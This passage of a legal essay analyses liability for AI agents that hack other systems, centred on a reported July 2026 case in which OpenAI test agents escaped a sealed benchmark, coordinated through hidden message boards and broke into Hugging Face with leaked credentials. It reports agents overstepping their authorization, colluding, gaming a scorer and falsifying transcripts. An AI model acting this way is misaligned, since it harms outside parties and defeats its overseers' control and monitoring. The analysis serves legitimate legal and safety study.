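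Business cases are usually more ambiguous. In 2020, Wells Fargo paid $3 billion and admitted that it had pressured employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, and that thousands of them had provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without customers' consent. The case shows that unreachable targets can lead to fraud, but not that executives chose them to get fraud without asking for it. Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of the bank's branch business, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination, an offence that concerned what she hid from regulators.

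Köbis and colleagues mention similar problems with software. A ride-sharing company's algorithm prompted drivers to move in ways that created artificial shortages and raised fares. A rental-pricing program, which its seller marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", led to a price-fixing lawsuit from the Justice Department in 2024. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development thinks it likely that nobody explicitly told such systems to cheat. That may well be true, but it could be true both of a company that never considered the risk and of one that hoped for the result. The rental slogan proves only that the seller wanted higher rents, which is lawful.

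None of these software cases shows that someone kept a goal vague to escape blame. Proving that would take evidence of the choice itself, such as a draft prompt that included the illegal method and a later version that left it out, or a message in which a manager wrote, "Don't tell it how, just give it the number." A person who rewrites a prompt may leave both versions on a server, while an official who hinted at an assassination in a private meeting might leave only other people's memories of the conversation.

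## Companies whose agents broke into other systems

The price-list owner set the goal, received the alerts and used the result herself. In a company, different people usually do these things, so a court must first decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. The problem became urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

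### Whose state of mind counts

American federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. This rule, called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it paid a local business association. His managers had told him not to do this, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction under competition law.

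This rule applies only if at least one employee had the required state of mind. Another federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several cheques at once for less than $10,000 each. The law required the bank to report these withdrawals, but it did not. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

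Other courts have resisted this "collective knowledge" doctrine. In 2010 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a False Claims Act verdict against a government contractor because the jury could have combined several employees' innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind that none of them had. Even the *Bank of New England* court combined only what employees knew and looked separately for proof that the bank had acted wilfully, so the doctrine does little to show what a company intended.

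Under the traditional identification rule in English law, a company has the state of mind of its "directing mind and will", usually its directors. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket charged a customer more than the advertised price for washing powder because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds did not count as Tesco for this purpose, and the company escaped conviction.

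The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the rule. If a senior manager acting within their authority commits an economic crime listed in the Act, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. The list includes fraud and bribery but not computer misuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained a clause applying the same rule to every offence.

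### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program inside a sealed-off environment and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Other safeguards were "intentionally not enabled".

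OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic reviews that the company uses for its customers. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests.

The agents escaped onto the internet, picked up login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and got into Hugging Face's own systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It found no tampering with the public models on its site, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*. A letter to OpenAI from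 fifteen state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions".

OpenAI then invited researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR (Wijk and Cotra) and Redwood Research (Greenblatt), to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. An internal research model accounted for most of the rest.

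### What the agents were after

OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions, and the attorneys general wrote that the agent meant to steal an answer key. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the messages and reasoning traces. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing.

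The agents' aim is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but it helps the company a little. OpenAI ran the test to measure its models' capabilities, and cheating would have made the score unreliable, so no one there had an obvious reason to want the break-in.

Some of the agents' reasoning would be damaging if a person had written it. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but continued. Another noted that its instructions covered the target program, "not external HF" (Hugging Face), but dropped its objection when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part. The second agent's remark suggests that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, though the instructions themselves would be better evidence.

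Suppose one of OpenAI's human testers had written "arguably unauthorized" and then broken into Hugging Face to pass an assigned test. Prosecutors could have charged the tester, and they might also have charged OpenAI under *respondeat superior*, even if every manager had forbidden the break-in. But an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so what it wrote does not give the company a guilty mind. A company that replaces human testers with agents may therefore be less likely to face prosecution, even though its tests are no less dangerous to others.

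The investigation also revealed a problem with trusting tool calls over a model's own sentences. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made the transcript show one command while they ran another. All the examples were small and easy to spot, and Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the scorer. Still, this makes an outside record, such as Hugging Face's server logs, more important.

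OpenAI let the three investigators read about 1,300 transcripts during six days at its offices. They used AI agents for much of the reading, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt points out that the company's safeguards and response were outside the scope of the investigation. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains very little about what OpenAI's staff knew.

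### What OpenAI's staff had seen

For that, the main source is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It describes several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
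| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using a message board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal system | OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Apparently nothing | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
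| 19 and 20 July | An alert led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's not knowing that its agents were attacking Hugging Face among the report's main findings. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI's technical report says the company's own alert came first. Which account is right affects how far to trust OpenAI's monitoring, but in both, OpenAI found out after the break-in was over.

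The collective knowledge doctrine would matter most for the decision to resume testing on 7 July. By then, OpenAI's employees collectively knew that agents had communicated with each other and reached the internet, and that someone had taken over an internal system. The leaders of the response apparently knew only some of this. Under *Bank of New England*, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew all of it. An English prosecutor relying on the senior-manager rule could not combine different employees' knowledge in this way, and would need one senior manager who had committed the offence.

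Even the combined knowledge falls short of what a computer-misuse charge requires, because knowing that agents have escaped onto the internet does not amount to knowing that they will break into another company. A closer warning came in May, when agents in two training runs used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the second episode to the July break-in. But if an employee spotted either episode at the time, the company had notice that its agents would use strangers' accounts on Hugging Face.

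OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". A claimant's lawyer would prefer "should", because it is close to an admission of carelessness. OpenAI did not concede in either document that anyone recognised the risk and decided to take it.

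### The other laboratories

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Lau and colleagues report that a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Tucker (2026) writes in the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a similar intrusion into another company, and that Google later made a similar disclosure.

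If Anthropic's staff believed the environment was sealed, that mistake is evidence that they did not act knowingly, and probably that they did not act recklessly either. They may still have been negligent for not checking. OpenAI is in a more difficult position because some of its staff had already seen agents get out. Any laboratory that repeats such a test will find it harder to claim surprise, since all four companies have now published warnings about their own models.

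### No order to break in

Tucker asked former Justice Department officials whether the companies could face prosecution. Kiran Raj, who held a senior post there, pointed out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act refers repeatedly to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally", and that nothing indicates the companies told their agents to enter another network. He thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to do so. He added that an agent's own intention would be hard to attribute to its company.

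Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutors' office in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, though he wasn't sure the comparison was fair to AI models.

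Raj has the stronger argument on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage, but only if the defendant first gained access intentionally and without authorization. England's Computer Misuse Act similarly covers reckless damage only if the defendant knew that the act was unauthorised. Careless or even reckless testing is therefore not enough for liability under either statute unless someone also intended or knew of the intrusion. Zweiback may have had other statutes in mind.

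A prosecutor could argue that a company that launches tens of thousands of agents after some have already escaped may be practically certain that a few more will escape. But that knowledge is only statistical, like that of the seller whose agents perform 10,000 tasks a month. OpenAI could also answer that it had fixed the flaws it knew about, and that the agents got out in July through a new one.

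There is more evidence of recklessness in how OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI switched off the hacking filters because they would have hidden what the models could do. That reason does not apply to the monitors, because watching a test need not change its result. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate afterwards, and to prove recklessness a prosecutor would need to show that someone recognised in July that testing without monitors was dangerous.

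The tasks may have added to the risk. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, some tasks were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. An employee who knew this, and that the agents almost never gave up, had some reason to expect them to cheat. OpenAI says it identified this pattern during its investigation, which suggests that nobody had connected the two facts beforehand.

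### What federal officials have said

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on intentional crime. Answering Senator Josh Hawley, he said the FBI should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He thought it would be wrong to punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal later altered.

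Patel's standard is narrower than the law, which often accepts knowledge in place of purpose. His example also doesn't fit OpenAI, because no criminal had altered its models. The company developed, deployed and used them itself. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was less specific, saying that the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

The White House has also issued an executive order that cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As Tucker describes it, the order directs prosecutors to pursue those who use AI to access computers illegally or to further other crimes. That description fits the price-list owner better than a laboratory whose test went wrong. An executive order can set prosecutors' priorities, but it can't change the mental element Congress wrote into the statute.

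By 24 September the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the intrusions. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought criminal charges against OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google over them.

### California's complaint

State officials have moved faster, using civil law. The fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, and Alabama's office subpoenaed the company later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 16 November, California sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance.

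The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their protections for testing, and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California also accuses the company of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring its own safety policy called for.

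California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. In a criminal case, the difference could decide the verdict, because an employee who ignored a sign had noticed it and may have been reckless, while one who missed it was negligent at most. California does not have to say which happened because its civil claims do not require proof that OpenAI intended the break-in.

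The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court would need to know when staff discovered each incident before treating this figure as evidence of knowledge. If OpenAI knew of 50 by 7 July, the decision to resume testing looks reckless. If it found nearly all of them while searching old logs in August, the incidents show that its monitoring was poor but not that anyone had been warned. The severity of each incident would also matter, since briefly opening a public web page is much less serious than taking over a server.

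California says it could not get these details. It served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These messages are poor evidence of what staff believed before the break-in, particularly if staff wrote them afterwards.

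OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out for something "every major AI lab" has found (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company also said that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Other laboratories' failures make it more plausible that capable engineers underestimated the same risk, though they do not show what OpenAI's staff knew in July.

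### The records that would matter

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material, including anything about when it learned of the intrusion, earlier unauthorised access by its agents, and staff requests for more safeguards. They also asked for records about every employee who knew of these things, which a court would need to decide whose knowledge counts. Records made before the break-in ended would be the most useful.

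| Internal record | What it could show | State of mind it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and task files for the test | Whether anyone named an outside target or told agents to use any source they could find | Purpose |
| Alerts and staff messages from 8 to 13 July | Whether anyone saw agents inside Hugging Face's systems and let them continue | Knowledge, and perhaps purpose |
| The late-May team's notes, with a list of recipients | Whether the people who resumed testing knew that agents had reached the internet | Recklessness |
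| Messages about the decision to resume on 7 July | Which risks staff discussed and why they thought the fixes were sufficient | Recklessness |
| Requests for more monitoring, and the replies | Whether a manager understood the danger and refused a practical precaution | Recklessness |
| Messages about leaving the monitors off | Whether the reason was cost, oversight or a wish not to see the results | Negligence, recklessness or wilful blindness |

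The attorneys general cite press reports that staff had found monitoring disconnected in earlier tests and had struggled to keep up with the data. An engineer who disconnects a monitor may be careless if the aim is to speed up the test, but wilfully blind if the aim is to avoid seeing what it might report.

The messages from 5 to 7 July are probably the most important. If the person who approved the restart wrote, "The agents can't get out any more," that would suggest an honest mistake, but a jury could easily find recklessness if that person wrote, "They'll probably find another way out, but we need the scores this week."

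## Rules that do not depend on proving intent

Those messages matter so much because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's intrusions would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout. Several proposals would impose liability without proof that anyone intended a break-in. They would still require evidence, but some records that reveal little about intent would become much more useful.

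### Judging conduct by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using AI programs, which have no intentions. They would hold the people who design, deploy and use these programs to objective standards. A court could presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, given what they know. It could ask whether they took reasonable care, or it could impose strict liability, which makes them pay for the harm however careful they were.

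Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime has no such state of mind. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot like a defective product and ask whether the companies that made and supplied it took steps such as filtering its output. For copyright, they suggest something like a safe harbour, which would protect a company that had done enough to reduce infringement even if some outputs still infringed. A similar rule for agents might protect a seller that had tested its agent for the use of stolen logins and blocked any it found.

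They argue that intent requirements exist to protect human liberty, which software does not exercise. That is a good reason not to ask what a chatbot intended, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement in a criminal case, where the defendant is a person who may go to prison. Presuming that she intended whatever was foreseeable would also bring back much of the rule that Parliament abolished in England in 1967.

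Under objective standards, replays of the price-list task would be some of the strongest evidence in the case, even though they are weak evidence of what the owner hoped for. A court would still need to decide what she knew about agents, or what a reasonable person in her position should have known. The seller's manual and warnings to customers would help it decide either question.

### Turning to civil claims

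In the Mondaq article that imagined the hospital with the dishonest billing agent, Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely more on civil statutes, which usually require a less serious mental state. In their other example, a small trading firm tells its agent to obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly banned spoofing. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a lot of it. Nobody at the firm knowingly broke the law, but a court might find the firm negligent for failing to train the agent properly. The best evidence would be a dated list of the training material and a record of who checked it.

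Some civil statutes double or triple the damages, which Peterson and Nolette think could be a sufficient deterrent in many cases. But some of these statutes still require proof of what somebody knew. The False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages for false bills, requires at least reckless disregard of the truth. A hospital that was merely careless would not owe those damages, although the government could still ask for its money back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows civil claims, but only for a violation of the Act. The price-list owner's rival would therefore have to prove the same intentional access as a prosecutor, though only as more likely than not. The rival might do better with a trade-secrets claim, for which "reason to know" can be enough.

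Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI did not cause it, or that somebody else shares the blame. AB 316 does not create a new claim, so a rival suing the owner for negligence would still have to prove that she failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss.

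The effect may be modest, because a defendant can switch from arguing that the agent acted by itself to arguing that nobody could have expected what it did, and the statute allows that second argument. The rival can at least test it by replaying the task and looking for earlier complaints about the same agent.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

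The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover the operators and developers of AI agents. The fullest summary is in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

| | Operator of an agent | Developer of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Knows that the agent will "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss | Knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking |
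| Conduct | Operates the agent | Failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |
| Liability | Criminal and civil | Criminal and civil |
| Useful records | Alerts the operator read, results of earlier tasks | Capability tests, safety settings, rejected requests for safeguards |

Murphy said executives could go to prison. The bill would also let the US and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers.

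The operator's standard is hard to interpret, because software has no state of mind and cannot be reckless in the ordinary legal sense. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had said the plan would make users liable for reckless deployment. On that reading, the price-list owner could be guilty if she had noticed the agent guessing a supplier's password the month before and sent the agent to the rival anyway. If the bill instead required her to know that the agent would cause damage, she would probably be innocent, and the bill would add much less to existing law.

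For developers, "should have known" is a negligence standard, which is stricter than the "reckless design" Hawley had described that week. A developer could not avoid liability by refusing to test whether its agent can hack. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that after several incidents no AI company can say it didn't know its agents were capable of hacking. That seems right, but knowledge of a capability is only statistical, so prosecutors would struggle to use this argument under current law. They would not need it under the bill, and most cases against developers would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

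Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, doubts that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology neutral. Congress could meet this objection by covering anyone who runs software they should know can break into computers. But that would also apply to security firms that use ordinary hacking tools, so the statute would need an exception for authorised testing.

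### A duty to prevent harm

In Britain, a company can already be guilty of failing to stop someone else's crime. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits an offence if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The section does not fit AI agents well, because an agent is not a person and cannot form the intention that fraud requires.

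*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes adapting this structure for AI. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a laboratory could not avoid liability by saying it was only running a test. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

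The prosecution could prove its part of the case with the victim's server logs, the agent's tool calls and evidence of the damage. The company would need its test reports, its alerts and the staff messages showing how it responded to them. A trial over the July intrusions would have been about whether OpenAI's fixes and monitoring were good enough, and the prosecution would not have had to prove that an employee expected the break-in.

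Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, proposes instead that courts treat a company's AI as its employee and apply *respondeat superior*. Slabe objects that the company's precautions would then be irrelevant to its guilt. A court would still have to find a guilty mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful behaviour. A pattern can be expensive to establish, and a single serious break-in may not amount to one.

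American law has some precedents for punishing a failure to prevent harm. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for rats in a warehouse, although employees ran it. His fine was $250. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to an offence based on its failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. That offence requires wilfulness, however, so it is a weaker precedent for convicting a company that only made a mistake.

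Under Slabe's offence, the owner in the price-list case would not be guilty because she did not develop the agent. The seller might make the same argument if it rented its model from another company, unless the statute defined "developed" to include building an agent around somebody else's model. The loss of one price list would also probably fall below any sensible threshold.

### The price list under three standards

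Suppose a legislature created a claim for unauthorised logins by AI agents, and the rival sued the owner on the original facts. The owner had seen no warning and did not know about the leaked password.

| Standard | What the rival must prove | Most useful records | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | She was aware of a serious risk of an unauthorised login and took it without good reason | Alerts she opened, earlier tasks she saw go wrong | Not liable |
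| Negligence | A reasonable owner would have foreseen the risk and done more to prevent it | Replays, the seller's manual, published warnings | Uncertain |
| Strict liability | Her agent logged in and caused the loss | The portal's server log, matched to the agent's tool calls | Liable |

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If the agent breaks in on 30 per cent of such tasks and each break-in costs the rival $20,000, the expected loss is $6,000 per task. If adding "Don't use anybody else's login" reduces the rate to 3 per cent, the expected loss falls to $600. Adding the sentence takes almost no effort and prevents $5,400 in expected loss, so an owner who leaves it out fails Hand's test if a reasonable owner would have known about the risk and the remedy. She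 can argue that owners of small firms do not know such things, but that argument gets weaker as more break-ins are reported in the news.

If she adds the sentence, the rival bears the remaining $600 under negligence law, while she pays it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore affects whether she uses the agent, as well as how she words the order. If the list is worth only $500 to her, she will not send the agent under strict liability, which is better overall because the task would cost others more than she gains. Steven Shavell made this general point about dangerous activities in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Strict liability would also remove the advantage that a vague order had in the earlier payoff model.

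But suppose the list would also save her customers $300. The task is now worth $800 in total and has an expected cost of $600, but she still expects to lose $100 under strict liability, so she skips a useful task. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) lists benefits to outsiders among the features that can distinguish AI from traditional products. He thinks such features call for adjusting tort law rather than creating a new system.

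### Fault, useful agents and small firms

Criminal punishment without fault is hard to justify, and sometimes unconstitutional. Peterson and Nolette cite American decisions holding that the constitutional guarantee of due process generally forbids serious criminal penalties without some personal blameworthiness. They still suggest that legislatures could lower the mental element of some crimes to negligence, or remove it altogether. The limit is clearer in Canada, where the Supreme Court held in 1985 that a law may not combine imprisonment with absolute liability, under which even a careful defendant is guilty. For many regulatory offences, Canadian courts instead let defendants avoid conviction by proving due diligence.

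Slabe relies on a similar defence. He accepts strict liability for compensation and for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, but thinks convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a criminal conviction expresses. Under his proposed offence, a careful company could still be convicted if it cannot prove its care. That risk seems tolerable for a large AI company, which decides what records it keeps and cannot go to prison. It would be much less tolerable for the owner, who would have to prove her care from a log she doesn't control.

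Some critics object that even modest liability might deter useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill sponsored by Hawley, would help set back American AI and the economy. Roll Call reports that Republican senators also stressed the need to compete with China at the Senate hearing on 30 September. But the AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, which the law already expects of drivers, doctors and most other people. The objection is stronger against strict liability, which Ohm recommended for AI developers at that hearing. Gabriel Weil, whom Slabe cites, defends strict liability by comparing frontier AI development to keeping wild animals. That comparison fits a test of hacking agents with their safeguards off better than it fits an agent that books hotels.

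Small users need a different rule, because the owner cannot run 100 test tasks before asking for a price list. The seller can run them once for thousands of customers and spread the cost through its prices. Section 199 addresses a similar problem by covering only large organisations. A negligence standard can also adjust to the defendant's position. A reasonable owner would read a prominent warning and leave the default safeguards on, while a reasonable seller would test its agent and respond to complaints.

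Dividing responsibility between them is harder. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a model maker, a cloud provider, a deployer and a user may all have contributed, and that open models make the division harder still. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections for developers and deployers. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, such as the rival, to sue AI developers. It would be sensible to let the rival recover from the seller without proving what the owner knew, as long as the owner still had to pay her share if she had been careless. Otherwise she would have little reason to word her orders carefully.

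### How each rule affects the log

A company's liability also influences which records it keeps. Suppose a seller's agents cause 100 break-ins in a year, and each leads to a claim for the same amount. The seller was careless in 30 of them, and in 8 of those its staff knew about the break-in and let it continue. Full logs would reveal all of this. Without logs, claimants could trace only 60 of the break-ins to the seller and would have trouble proving what its staff knew or should have done.

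| Rule | Claims lost with full logs | Claims lost without logs |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove knowledge | 8 | 1 |
| The claimant must prove carelessness | 30 | 10 |
| The seller must prove reasonable care | 30 | 60 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 60 |

If liability depends on knowledge, a seller benefits when its staff stay uninformed. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this benefit, but only if somebody already suspected a problem.

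In this example, a duty of care solves the problem only if the seller has to prove that it was careful, which good logs can show. If the claimant has to prove carelessness, the seller does better without logs, because they would help prove 30 claims against it. A court could change that by treating the failure to keep a log as careless in itself. That would be reasonable for an agent that can sign in to other people's systems, but less so for one that only drafts emails.

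Under strict liability, the seller's precautions are irrelevant to the claim, so the seller cannot avoid liability by using a log to show that it was careful. The log may help a victim trace the break-in. The seller would still have some reasons to keep logs, such as fixing bugs, satisfying an insurer and recovering part of the loss from the model provider or the user. But these reasons might lead it to keep the user's instructions and discard the warnings its own staff received.

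A separate duty to keep records would address this. The EU's logging duties will do so only for high-risk systems, which probably do not include the price-list agent. A bipartisan American bill would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, so keeping them would let investigators rerun a task after the developer had retired the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, told the Senate hearing that companies should also preserve agents' reasoning traces. Those traces may not explain an agent's action correctly, but they can help investigators decide what to examine.

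A duty to preserve records after an incident does not help if the company never made them, so a legislature would also have to say what an agent must record from the start. For the price-list agent, a log of the instructions, the tool calls, the model version, and each approval request, with the times it appeared and the user answered, would fill most of the gaps. The penalty for a missing record should fall on whoever controlled the logging. A court should not presume that a missing record would have hurt the owner's case if the seller failed to keep it to save money on storage, because she had no part in that decision.
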